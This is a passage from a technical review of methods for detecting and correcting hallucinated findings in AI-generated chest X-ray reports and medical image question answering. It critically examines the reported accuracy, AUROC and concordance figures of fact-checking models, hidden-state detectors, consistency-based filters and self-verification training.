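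The false boxes come from real cases of the same finding, so each is a plausible location for it. The largest source, Chest ImaGenome, provided 243,311 images with 1.6 million real findings. The researchers made 27.0 million fake findings from these, about 17 for each real one.

These labels are easy to produce, but some are wrong. The extraction program is about 97 percent accurate, and most of its mistakes involve negation. If it reads "no edema" as "edema", the training data will contain a false finding marked real, and reversing it will produce a true finding marked fake. The region detector has a precision of 0.896 and a recall of 0.881, so some of the boxes are also wrong.

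The researchers list four types of error in generated reports: false findings, wrong locations, omissions and wrong severity. They simulate only the first two. In the edema example, the label leaves out the word "moderate", so the model would treat reports of moderate and severe edema as identical. Wang and Li give overstated or understated severity its own category, and an omission can receive the highest rating on their scale, "clinically dangerous".

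### Training the network

Training combines two objectives. One makes the vector for an image more similar to the vectors for its real findings than to those for the fakes. For an image with a set R of real findings and a set K of fake ones, the contrastive loss is:

L_contrast = −(1/|R|) Σ_{f in R} log [ exp(s_f / τ) / Σ_{a in K} exp(s_a / τ) ]

Here s_f is the cosine similarity between the image vector and the vector for finding f. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Unlike CLIP's usual training, which matches each image with one text, this version allows several real findings per image.

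Suppose, with invented numbers, that "edema present" has a similarity of 0.6 to our image, "edema absent" has 0.3, "lung cyst present" has 0.1, and τ is 0.1. The loss for edema is −2.87. If the similarity of the real finding were only 0.2, the loss would be 1.13. Training lowers the loss, so it raises the similarity of the real finding relative to the fakes.

The other objective concerns the model's output. A small network joins the image vector and the finding vector, and predicts five numbers: four for the box and one, p, for the probability that the finding is real. If b is the correct box, b̂ the predicted one and E the correct label, the loss in its usual form is:

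L_output = |b̂ − b| + (1 − GIoU(b̂, b)) + |b̂ − b|² − [E log p + (1 − E) log(1 − p)]

The first three terms penalise a misplaced box. GIoU, or generalised intersection over union, measures how well two boxes overlap and also accounts for the distance between boxes that do not touch. The papers print this term with the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint because it would train the network to reduce the overlap. Absent findings have a box of size zero, for which the overlap term works poorly, so the researchers added the squared error to keep training stable. The last term penalises a wrong verdict. For the real edema, this penalty is 0.11 if the model gives a probability of 0.9 and 1.61 if it gives 0.2.

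This is multitask training in a fairly strict sense, because the same vectors have to support the verdict and the box.

### Checking a generated report

Suppose a generator describes the same X-ray as showing "moderate edema in the left lung". The extraction program produces the label "edema, present, left lung". The fact-checking model receives the image and "edema present", without the location. If it works correctly, it classifies the edema as real and draws a box over the right lung. The region detector separately draws a box over the left lung, the location given in the report. The two boxes do not overlap, so a radiologist who sees both on the image can tell that the report has the wrong side.

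The model therefore detects a wrong location by comparing boxes, without using its real-or-fake prediction. Mahmood and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that they removed the written location from the finding before training, so a relocated fake has exactly the same input as the original but the opposite label. With one original and two relocated copies, the best probability the network could learn for "real" is one third, and a threshold of 0.5 would label the real finding fake. The 2025 paper mentions avoiding repeats and contradictions among the fakes, but does not explain whether this applies to relocated copies.

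### Accuracy when most findings are fake

Mahmood and colleagues report that the model classified 90 to 94 percent of findings correctly on four datasets. The table compares these results with those of a rule that calls every finding fake. The rule's percentages are based on counts for whole datasets, so they apply to the test portions only if those have the same mix of real and fake findings.

| Dataset | Real findings | Fake findings | Always "fake" | 2023 sentence classifier | Fact-checking model |
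|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome gold | 4,063 | 23,463 | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| MS-CXR | 2,247 | 24,338 | 92% | 78% | 94% |
| ChestX-ray8 | 1,571 | 10,137 | 87% | 81% | 92% |
| VinDr-CXR | 47,973 | 132,632 | 73% | 83% | 90% |

On MS-CXR, the model beats the rule by only about two points. With that mix, very different detectors could reach 94 percent accuracy. If all the mistakes were fakes accepted as real, the false acceptance rate would be about 7 percent and the balanced accuracy 97 percent. If all the mistakes were real findings rejected as fake, the model would reject 71 percent of the real findings, and its balanced accuracy would be about 65 percent. The VinDr-CXR result is better evidence because the model beats the rule there by about 17 points.

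The sentence classifier would do worse than the rule on three of the four datasets, which makes it a weak point of comparison.

The relocated copies make the figures harder to interpret. When a real finding and its relocated copy have the same input, accepting both or rejecting both gets one right and one wrong, so a model cannot gain accuracy on such pairs. Either the evaluation left these copies out, which would change the mix in the table, or the model gained its advantage on other findings, such as absent ones, which have no location to change. Separate error rates for real findings and for each type of fake would show which explanation is correct.

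It is also unclear how much of the accuracy depends on the image. Some findings are rare in real reports but available as random substitutes, so "lung cyst present" is probably fake whatever the X-ray shows. "Pneumothorax absent" is common in real reports, so its reversal, "pneumothorax present", is also likely to be fake. A classifier could learn both patterns from the text of the findings alone. The ablation does not measure this effect, because all four architectures it compares receive the image.

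*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* shows how large such an effect can be. In an early test of RAD-LINTER with errors inserted into reports, a model that received only the report reached an F1 of 90.5 percent. The researchers then changed the test so that each report appeared equally often with image scores that agreed with it and scores that did not, which limited a report-only model to at most 50 percent. The same remedy would suit the fact-checking model, with each finding tested on equal numbers of images where it is real and where it is fake.

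### What joint training adds

The ablation compares the full model with three variants. The first replaces the contrastive loss with ordinary cross-entropy. The second uses separate output branches and losses for the box and the verdict. The third attaches the output network to a generic, ready-made CLIP encoder instead of training the two together. Each cell gives accuracy, then the mean overlap between predicted and correct boxes.

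| Dataset | Full model | Cross-entropy encoder | Separate branches | Ready-made encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome gold | 0.92 / 0.54 | 0.88 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.51 | 0.89 / 0.38 |
| MS-CXR | 0.94 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.89 / 0.49 | 0.89 / 0.39 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.42 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.88 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.47 | 0.89 / 0.37 |

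The overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size have an overlap of 0.5 if one sits a third of its width to the side of the other. The full model's overlap of 0.49 to 0.57 is therefore good enough to show which lung a finding is in, but less useful for locating a small nodule. MAIRA-2, a report generator that also marks locations, did worse, with 0.39 to 0.51.

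Joint training mainly improved the boxes. The full model scored 12 to 16 points higher than the ready-made encoder on overlap but only zero to five points higher on accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the ready-made encoder also lacks the contrastive training on real and fake findings.

The separate-branches variant was four to five points less accurate than the full model, which suggests that verdicts are more accurate when verdict and box prediction share more of the network. But every version in the ablation learned to predict locations, so it doesn't show whether learning locations helps a model recognise false findings. Testing that would require training the same network on verdicts alone.

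### Agreement across seven generators

The most impressive number in the 2025 paper is a concordance of 0.997 between the model's assessment of generated reports and an assessment based on the ground truth. The researchers collected reports from seven generators, including XrayGPT, MAIRA-2 and a hospital's own GPT-4 system, and gave each report an error score:

RQ = 1 − ½(V + O)

V is the share of the report's findings that the model judges real, and O is half the mean overlap between the locations named in the report and those the model predicts. If a report has four findings, the model accepts three, and the mean overlap is 0.5, then V is 0.75, O is 0.25 and RQ is 0.5. Even a perfect report has an RQ of 0.25, so the score is not a percentage of wrong findings. (The printed formula divides by the sum of the verdicts, which would make V equal to 1 for every report. Dividing by the number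 of findings is the likely intention, since RQ could otherwise never exceed 0.5 and the published values reach 0.744.)

The published results give two average RQs for each generator on each dataset, one from the model and one from the ground truth. For example, the generator RGRG's reports on Chest ImaGenome gold average 0.541 from the model and 0.537 from the ground truth. Seven generators and four datasets make 28 pairs of averages. The concordance coefficient for these pairs is 0.997, so the headline figure almost certainly measures agreement between averages.

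The two assessments rank the seven generators in the same order on three datasets, and on the fourth they differ only in where they place XrayGPT and MAIRA-2. This is a strong result for comparing generators. A hospital choosing between products could use such a ranking without paying radiologists to write reference reports.

But matching averages do not show that the model catches individual errors. Suppose that 30 of 100 findings are wrong and a detector flags 30 at random. Its estimate of the error rate would be right, but on average it would catch only nine of the 30 errors. A radiologist reading one report needs to know which finding is wrong. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) tests a verifier that judges machine-written reports sentence by sentence, and reports better results than methods that use the generator's internal signals.

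The ground-truth score also does not account for omissions. Because the model cannot detect missed findings, Mahmood and colleagues restricted the ground truth to findings that match those in the generated report. A generator that mentioned only the obvious abnormalities could score well on both assessments.

### Removing the errors

In the 2024 paper, Mahmood and colleagues also used the verdicts to correct reports. Their system deletes the words for each finding that the model classifies as fake, and the language model Llama 3.2 turns the remaining fragment into a proper sentence. Across six generators, the corrected reports scored 36 to 45 percent higher than the originals on an average of three measures of similarity to the reference report.

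Two of their examples show why a higher score does not make a report safe. In one, the model rejects a left pleural effusion, but the corrected sentence begins "An abnormality was found", which still implies that something is wrong. In the other, the model rejects the statement that there is no pneumothorax. If the model is right, the patient has a pneumothorax, yet the corrected sentence replaces a dangerous error with a broader false reassurance, listing several absent findings and ruling out "other significant abnormalities". Flagging the sentence for a radiologist would have been better.

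The 2023 classifier, which deleted whole sentences, had a similar problem. Mahmood and colleagues reported an improvement of about 16 percent on 198 machine-written reports, but their formula counted unchanged reports as successes. The classifier brought 60 reports closer to the radiologist's version, left 55 unchanged and moved 83 further away.

### From artificial errors to natural ones

A detector trained on artificial errors may learn to recognize how researchers made them. The seven generators' reports contained natural machine errors, but the averages do not show how many the model caught. Some of the most direct tests on natural errors come from detectors that read only the text of radiologists' reports. These detectors cannot check a report against the scan, but training them on artificial errors carries the same risk.

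Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, used 30,633 cancer reports from Oxford hospitals. They altered conclusions to no longer match the detailed findings, for example by swapping left and right or "mild" and "severe". They then trained small language models of 6 to 94 million parameters to detect these mismatches. The largest model caught 97.3 percent of the artificial errors in the test set and wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of the unaltered reports.

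The researchers repeated the training without certain pairs of severity words, such as "mild" and "severe", and tested the models on errors that used those words. Recall fell by 1.5 to 25.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the pair. The models had learned something general about severity, but part of their success depended on training on those particular words.

They also found seven test reports in which a clinician had later documented a real error. The best of their models caught the four left-right errors, the only type among the seven that it had trained on, and missed two typing errors and a missing "no". Seven cases are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 90 percent), but the pattern suggests that the choice of artificial errors matters as much as their number.

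Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on natural errors in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*. They asked GPT-4 to write chest X-ray reports and insert four types of error: negation, left-right, changes to key details, and transcription. The inserted errors were unreliable. Two radiology experts checked 198 of them and confirmed the intended type in only 159 (80 percent), including 30 of 48 negation errors. A fine-tuned Llama-3-70B reached an average F1 of 0.780 on the test set.

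Sun and colleagues then ran that model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real hospital reports. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports (50 percent), and at least one did in 163 (82 percent). The fine-tuned model alone had achieved higher precision on the artificial test set, at 83 to 91 percent. The radiologists disagreed about 64 of the 200 reports, so natural errors are also harder to define than inserted ones. Nobody reviewed the unflagged reports, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

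Some of this drop would occur even if natural errors looked the same as artificial ones, because natural errors are much rarer. The 15-million-parameter model that Warr and colleagues trained caught 94.7 percent of errors and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of correct reports. Their test set had 8,500 altered reports and 3,000 unaltered ones, so about 98 percent of the model's warnings were right. They cite an error rate of 3 to 5 percent of interpretations in practice. If 40 of every 1,000 hospital reports contained an error, the same model would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag 56 correct reports, so only 40 percent of its warnings would be right.

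## Detecting errors from the generator's internal activations or repeated answers

Other detectors use evidence from the generator itself instead of learning from altered reports. The generator's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, may differ between true and false claims. If it writes about the same scan several times, its false claims may also vary more than its true ones. ReXTrust is trained on the activations, while RadFlag, discrete semantic entropy and UniVRSE compare repeated outputs and need no training.

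### Training a detector on hidden states

Each layer of a vision-language model computes a hidden state for every word fragment. A hidden state is a list of numbers that combines information about the fragment, the text before it and the image. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar, 2024) trained a network to estimate from these hidden states whether a finding is false.

ReXTrust uses MedVersa, one of the five models in the Seoul study of emergency X-rays, as its generator. It splits each MedVersa report into single findings, so a sentence that rules out three conditions becomes three findings. For each finding, it collects MedVersa's layer 16 hidden states for all the word fragments. If "No pneumothorax" takes up five fragments, the input is five vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

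ReXTrust reduces each vector to 1,024 numbers and adds a code for its position. A self-attention step then updates each fragment's vector using the others, so that "left" can affect how the network treats "effusion". The network then averages the vectors and converts the result into a risk between 0 and 1.

GPT-4o produced the training labels by comparing each finding with the radiologist's report on the same scan. A finding counted as correct if the report fully supported it, and as a hallucination if the report supported it only partly or not at all. This method provides naturally occurring errors without paying doctors to label them, but a true finding that the radiologist left out of the report counts as a hallucination. ReXTrust may therefore have learned, in part, which findings radiologists tend to mention.

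The reports came from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. Hardy and colleagues used 1,923 studies from 231 patients to train ReXTrust and 424 studies from 58 other patients to test it. Once trained, ReXTrust does not need a reference answer.

| Detector | Evidence | AUROC, all findings |
|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | Hidden states, with training | 0.875 |
| ReXTrust without self-attention | Hidden states, with training | 0.868 |
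| RadFlag | Agreement between sampled reports | 0.800 |
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about each word fragment | 0.736 |
| UNIHD | Separate tools that check the image | 0.657 |
| CCP | Probability of wordings with the same meaning | 0.654 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of several samples, without training | 0.603 |

EigenScore also uses hidden states, but it only measures how similar they are across repeated outputs, and it performed worst. Access to hidden states is evidently not enough. Self-attention added less than one point, so most of ReXTrust's advantage must come from training on labelled examples.

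The AUROC was 0.896 on clinically significant findings. GPT-4o also selected these findings. It rated a statement that a condition is absent by how serious the condition would be, so "no pneumothorax" counts as an emergency finding. A clinician reviewed 30 findings that GPT-4o had judged significant and 30 that it had judged less serious. The clinician moved eight of the less serious findings into the significant group and moved none out of it, so the significant group probably leaves out some serious findings.

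ReXTrust's performance varies widely between conditions. Hardy and colleagues examined the findings with ReXTrust's most confident scores, those in the top and bottom quarters. They report micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy if it covers both classes. The published values are consistent with this, since they fit whole counts of correct verdicts. On this reading, ReXTrust correctly classified 91 percent of findings that mention pneumonia and 84 percent of those that mention pleural effusion, but only 62 percent (109 of 176) of those that mention pneumothorax, which can be an emergency.

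### Checking a claim against further reports

RadFlag, which Rajpurkar had developed with other colleagues shortly before, uses only the generator's text. It has the generator write several more reports on the same scan at a different temperature, the setting that controls how often the generator picks less likely words. For each claim in the original report, it calculates the share of the new reports that support it.

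Suppose a report mentions a small pleural effusion and a rib fracture. If eight of ten further reports mention the effusion and one mentions the fracture, the claims have support of 0.8 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the fracture. RadFlag needs no labelled errors, except perhaps a few to choose the threshold.

On the ReXTrust test set, RadFlag had an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.875 for ReXTrust. Both methods scored the same findings, so the difference is a fair estimate of how much training improved detection, at least for these 58 patients and the generator ReXTrust was trained on.

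Scores from different papers are much harder to compare. For LLaVA-Med's reports on MIMIC-CXR, *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* gives RadFlag an AUROC of 0.531, barely above chance. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, gives it 0.703. The first paper took its labels from GREEN, a model that scores radiology reports, while the second kept only labels on which two language models agreed. The two scores differ by 0.172, more than twice ReXTrust's lead over RadFlag.

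### Measuring how much repeated answers differ

Discrete semantic entropy applies the same idea to questions. The generator answers a question several times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning, whatever their wording. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

DSE = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

Take ten answers that fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so:

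DSE = −(0.7 log₁₀ 0.7 + 0.2 log₁₀ 0.2 + 0.1 log₁₀ 0.1) = 0.108 + 0.140 + 0.100 ≈ 0.35

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 1 if they all meant different things. A user sets a limit and withholds the answer to any question with a higher entropy. The user would withhold the answer to this question with a limit of 0.3 but not with a limit of 0.6.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested this filter on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two general-purpose OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. They used 500 questions from the VQA-Med 2019 benchmark and 206 clinical images that needed a diagnosis. Each model answered every question 15 times at a high temperature to measure the entropy, and once at a low temperature to give the answer that was scored.

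| Model | Entropy limit | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers let through | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 706 | 51.7% | 341 of 341 | 0 of 365 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 65.9% | 170 of 341 | 36 of 365 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 76.3% | 79 of 341 | 110 of 365 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 706 | 54.8% | 319 of 319 | 0 of 387 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 60.4% | 248 of 319 | 9 of 387 |
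| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 68.3% | 158 of 319 | 46 of 387 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts and percentages. The paper prints 62.9 percent instead of 65.9 and 63.8 percent instead of 68.3, but its figures for each dataset and for the gain in accuracy support the higher values.

The filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52 to 76 percent by withholding 372 of 706 answers, 110 of which were correct. Its false acceptance rate was 23 percent. With the same limit, the filter withheld only 207 of GPT-4.1's answers, but the false acceptance rate was 50 percent. The two models' answers vary to different degrees, so a limit that suits one model may be too loose for another.

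Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the mix of questions. VQA-Med 2019 has four equal groups of questions, on the type of image, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4.1 answered 80 percent of the questions in the first three groups correctly, but only 13 percent of those about abnormalities. The filter kept 373 of the 500 questions, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on these was 76.1 percent. Refusing every question about an abnormality would have kept 375, with an accuracy of 80.0 percent, without needing repeated answers. For GPT-4o, the filter did better than this rule, with an accuracy of 79.0 percent on 305 questions compared with 74.1 percent on 375.

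A hospital would mostly want to ask about abnormalities. GPT-4.1's answers to 31 of the 125 abnormality questions were consistent enough to pass the stricter limit, and only three of the 31 were right.

### Adding a distorted image

A model may repeat a false answer because the answer depends more on the wording of the question, or on what is common in medical text, than on the scan. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect this by also asking the question about a noisy copy of the image. If the answer stays the same when the image is hard to read, it may not depend on the image.

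UniVRSE samples ten answers for the original image, with small changes such as cropping and rotation, and ten for the noisy copy. It groups them by meaning and adds up the probabilities that the generator assigned to the answers in each group. If P is the resulting list of group probabilities for the original image and P′ the list for the noisy one, UniVRSE calculates:

P_contrast = softmax(2P − P′)

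Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The risk score is the entropy of these shares, calculated with natural logarithms.

Suppose the generator gives "effusion" a probability of 0.9 and "no effusion" 0.1 for the original image. If it gives the same probabilities for the noisy image, the shares are 0.69 and 0.31, and the entropy is 0.62. If the probability of "effusion" falls to 0.4 for the noisy image, the shares are 0.86 and 0.14, and the entropy is 0.41. The answer that depends more on the image gets the lower risk, as intended.

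But the formula fails in the most extreme case, when a generator gives the same answer whatever the image shows. All 20 answers then form one group, whose share is 1, so the entropy is 0, the lowest possible risk. A generator that responds to the image would seem riskier. For example, if it always answers "effusion" for the original image and "no effusion" for the noisy one, the entropy is about 0.19.

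For reports, the language model DeepSeek-V3 splits the text into single claims and writes a question for each, with the claim as the expected answer. UniVRSE then scores each question by how much the generator's new answers vary, without comparing them with the claim. If the report describes an effusion but the generator consistently answers "no effusion", UniVRSE assigns a low risk score even though the answers contradict the report. RadFlag would catch this contradiction because it counts support for the original claim.

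Liao and colleagues tested three generators on four sets of questions and two sets of reports. DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the hallucinations by comparing each output with the reference answer. The table gives the AUROC for MedGemma's outputs.

| Test set | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (200 radiology questions) | 0.702 | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| SLAKE (645 radiology questions) | 0.674 | 0.679 | 0.696 |
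| Path-VQA (3,357 pathology questions) | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.592 |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA (7,908 chest X-ray questions) | 0.525 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| CheXpertPlus (234 chest X-ray reports) | 0.565 | 0.568 | 0.590 |
| IU-Xray (590 chest X-ray reports) | 0.561 | 0.578 | 0.631 |

The paper claims that UniVRSE had the highest AUROC throughout, but it scored slightly below both other methods on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, where all three were close to chance. Results for the other two generators were often better, reaching 0.817 for HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports on IU-Xray. In an ablation with MedGemma on VQA-RAD, comparison with the noisy image raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.744, and small changes to the original image brought it to 0.763.

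Liao and colleagues prefer untrained methods partly because they argue that trained detectors often fail on unseen data. But unlike the results for discrete semantic entropy, their ranking scores do not show how many answers a hospital would have to withhold to reach a given accuracy.

### When the generator is consistently wrong

All the methods that compare repeated answers measure consistency, so they miss errors that the generator repeats every time. For example, if the generator always mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, all ten reports describe a pneumothorax, RadFlag finds full support for that finding, and the semantic entropy is zero. Sampling more reports would not help because they would contain the same mistake.

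In one example from Wienholt and colleagues' 2025 preprint, GPT-4o wrongly identified an image as an MRI scan without contrast, with an entropy of 0. They call such confident errors a significant remaining risk and advise having a radiologist check any answer that passes the filter before acting on it.

Hidden states could in principle avoid this problem. ReXTrust was trained to predict whether a finding matched the radiologist's report, so it can still assign a high risk to a finding that MedVersa repeats every time. This would work if the hidden states contained evidence against the finding. For example, the image encoder might pass on the signs of a normal lung while the language model writes "effusion" because of patterns it learned from text.

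If the encoder missed the relevant detail, ReXTrust could still learn that MedVersa is often wrong about a certain kind of finding, such as the position of a tube. It could then assign a high risk to all such findings, but not identify which patient's report was wrong.

The hidden states may also encode much the same uncertainty that repeated answers reveal. Hardy and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple classifier predicted semantic entropy from a language model's activations. A detector that learned only this uncertainty would also miss errors the generator repeats consistently.

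ReXTrust outperforms RadFlag, which suggests that it learned more than how well sampled reports agree. When Hardy and colleagues combined the two, giving ReXTrust a weight of 0.8 and RadFlag 0.2, the AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.882, so agreement between reports added little to ReXTrust's predictions. But ReXTrust's extra information could be about kinds of findings rather than individual scans. A direct test would use only the claims that every sampled report supports and measure how well ReXTrust separates the true ones from the false. Hardy and colleagues' overall scores do not separate these claims from the rest.

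### Testing an answer against the image

Two methods from 2026, which also need no training, test an answer against the image rather than only checking its consistency. *V-Loop* (Jin, Liao and Xia, 2026) reverses the question. If the generator locates a pneumothorax in the left upper lung, V-Loop asks which abnormality is in the left upper lung, while steering the generator's attention to the parts of the image it used for its first answer. Any answer other than "pneumothorax" counts as a sign of hallucination. On open-ended questions, V-Loop had the highest AUROC in eight of nine combinations of dataset and generator, with values from 0.600 to 0.729 across all nine. However, the comparison allowed RadFlag and semantic entropy only two sampled answers each. It also left out VASE, the predecessor of UniVRSE, which scored 0.709 against V-Loop's 0.660 for MedGemma on VQA-Med 2019. A generator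 that firmly mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax may also answer "pneumothorax" to the reversed question, in which case V-Loop would miss the error.

Counter-Evidence Verification covers the relevant region with a black box and has the generator describe the image again. If the generator still reports an effusion when the box hides the area where it should be, the claim does not depend on that area. This can expose a false claim that the generator makes regardless of what the image shows. But if the generator has misread a real shadow as an effusion, the false claim may disappear when the shadow is covered and so seem well grounded.

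For such cases the method also judges whether the claim is factually correct, but the Counter-Evidence Verification paper does not explain how it does this without a reference answer. In the paper's ablation on MIMIC-CXR, this judgement improved F1 more than the black box did. F1 was 0.506 with neither, 0.546 with the box alone, 0.599 with the judgement alone and 0.611 with both. The average AUROC gain of 3.9 points comes from the abstract, while the text gives 3.1 and the gain calculated from the results table is 3.0.

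The original method tests only claims that a finding is present, so it cannot catch a false "no pneumothorax". The follow-up paper's method also tests claims that a finding is absent, and it needs no reference answer during checking. For MedGemma's reports on MIMIC-CXR, its AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.766 for VASE.

### The access each method needs

A hospital that buys a generator as an online service usually receives only its text, which rules out several of these methods.

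| Method | Access to the generator | Extra work for each check |
|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | Hidden states | One pass through a small trained network |
| RadFlag | Text only | Several more reports |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text only | 15 more answers and 210 comparisons of meaning |
| UniVRSE | Probabilities of word fragments | 20 more answers |
| V-Loop | Attention inside the model, which it also changes | One more answer |
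| Counter-Evidence Verification | Text only, but with altered images | One more output for each claim, and a model that locates findings |

ReXTrust needs a generator whose weights the hospital or developer can run directly. It would also have to be retrained on newly labelled findings for each new generator, whose hidden states would have different meanings and perhaps a different size. Hardy and colleagues expect the design to work with other generators, but they tested it only on MedVersa.

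The text-only methods avoid this preparation but cost more per use. Wienholt and colleagues estimated about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o at the prices they assumed, including $0.61 for comparing meanings. If the calls ran in parallel, an answer would take about six seconds instead of three. At the same rate, checking a report with 15 findings, with one question per finding, would cost about $11.

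## Training one model both to answer and to check

MediHallDetector learned both to answer medical questions and to detect errors, but its developers used it only to grade other models. If the model that writes the answers also learned to check them, asking it one more question could replace using a separate detector or generating a report a dozen times. Researchers have mostly tried this outside medicine, on everyday photographs and mathematics problems. Their results are encouraging, but some training methods leave out the questions that a model always gets wrong, which are the ones a self-check most needs to catch.

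### Models that reject what they have just written

The main reason to expect a gain is that a model often judges more accurately than it writes. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B, the general model MediHallDetector started from, describe 500 photographs. In one example, it described a clock on a wall that had none, but when asked "Is there a clock in the image?", it answered no.

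The researchers asked the model directly about each invented object and deleted the ones it now rejected. The share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 49.0 to 36.0 percent, and the share of invented objects among all objects mentioned fell from 14.3 to 9.3 percent. The researchers attribute the difference between the model's descriptions and its direct answers to the text it has already written. Once a description mentions a sofa and a lamp, "clock" is a likely word whatever the photograph shows, and a direct question removes that influence.

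However, they asked only about objects they already knew to be invented, so the test could not penalize the model for rejecting real ones. A model that answered no to every question would have brought both figures to zero. Many errors also remain. Out of 1,000 objects mentioned, 143 would be invented, and to reach 9.3 percent the model would have to reject about 55 of them and confirm the other 88.

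In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked models about real objects as well as invented ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 44 to 62 percent of the objects they had invented, and their probability of answering yes separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. Wang and Lai then used these answers to block objects while the model was writing. With a threshold set to block about 20 percent of mentions, this reduced the number of invented objects in 500 LLaVA descriptions from 431 to 210, but also removed 76 of the 1,232 real ones.

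The models confirmed the remaining 38 to 56 percent of the objects they had invented, with probabilities similar to those for real objects, so no threshold could separate the two. A simple classifier using the models' hidden states placed 68 to 82 percent of these confirmed inventions among the riskiest 35 percent of mentions, compared with only 17 to 29 percent of the real objects that the models also confirmed. At least for photographs, hidden states can therefore contain evidence against a claim that the model repeats when asked. Hardy and colleagues did not test this for ReXTrust.

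The gap between writing an answer and judging it may be smaller for medical images. If a model mentions a clock that isn't in a picture, the error probably comes from the text, since the clock's absence is easy to see. But when the encoder has missed a faint nodule, asking about it directly cannot restore it. The models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted most of their own wrong answers when they had not been trained in verification.

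### Turning the self-check into training data

Chen, Yang and colleagues developed OSCAR, a method that uses the gap to train a better generator. The model writes a description one sentence at a time and proposes several candidates for each sentence, so the possible descriptions form a tree. A search procedure explores the branches and gives each candidate two rewards.

- For the first reward, the model judges whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image. The reward is the probability that it answers no.
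- For the second, the model completes the description, and a program compares the objects in it with a list made by human annotators. If any object is missing from the list, the reward is 0. Otherwise the model rates the description's logic, fluency and repetition from 0 to 10, and the reward is a tenth of that rating.

The search adds the two rewards and passes the values back up the tree, so an early sentence that tends to lead to later inventions gets a low value. The researchers then pair the best complete description with the worst, and the best sentence at each step with its worst alternative. Each pair becomes a training example for direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text y⁺ more probable relative to the worse text y⁻:

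L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before this round of training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set β to 0.1. At the start of the round, π equals π₀, so the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of the better text then rises by 2 and that of the worse text falls by 3, the loss falls to 0.47.

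After three rounds of training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 49.0 to 27.6 percent. This was a larger drop than deleting rejected objects achieved, and the trained model needs no extra questions when in use. But its descriptions also covered fewer of the real objects in AMBER, another benchmark of photographs, falling from 49.6 to 45.7 percent. A similar loss of coverage in radiology reports would mean omitted findings.

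The model's judgement improved less. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 72.2 to 75.8 percent, and F1 on POPE, a similar benchmark, rose from 85.9 to 86.2. OSCAR rewards the model for what it writes but not for correct verdicts.

The method also depends on human labels, despite the term "self-calibration." After one round of training with the self-check reward alone, 45.6 percent of descriptions still contained an invented object. The share was 44.0 percent with only the second reward, which uses the annotators' list, and 32.0 percent with both. A medical version would presumably need a reliable list of findings for each training scan.

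In a related experiment, researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 detailed descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, which sees images better. The share of responses with hallucinations on the AMBER benchmark rose from 31.2 to 62.7 percent. The researchers attribute this to the weaker model learning to mention details it could not see, and so to guess. Radiologists' reports might have the same effect on a generator with a weak encoder, though the experiment did not involve medical images.

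### Separate rewards for answering and verifying

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded verdicts directly. They used reinforcement learning to train text-only Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with known answers. In this method, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable.

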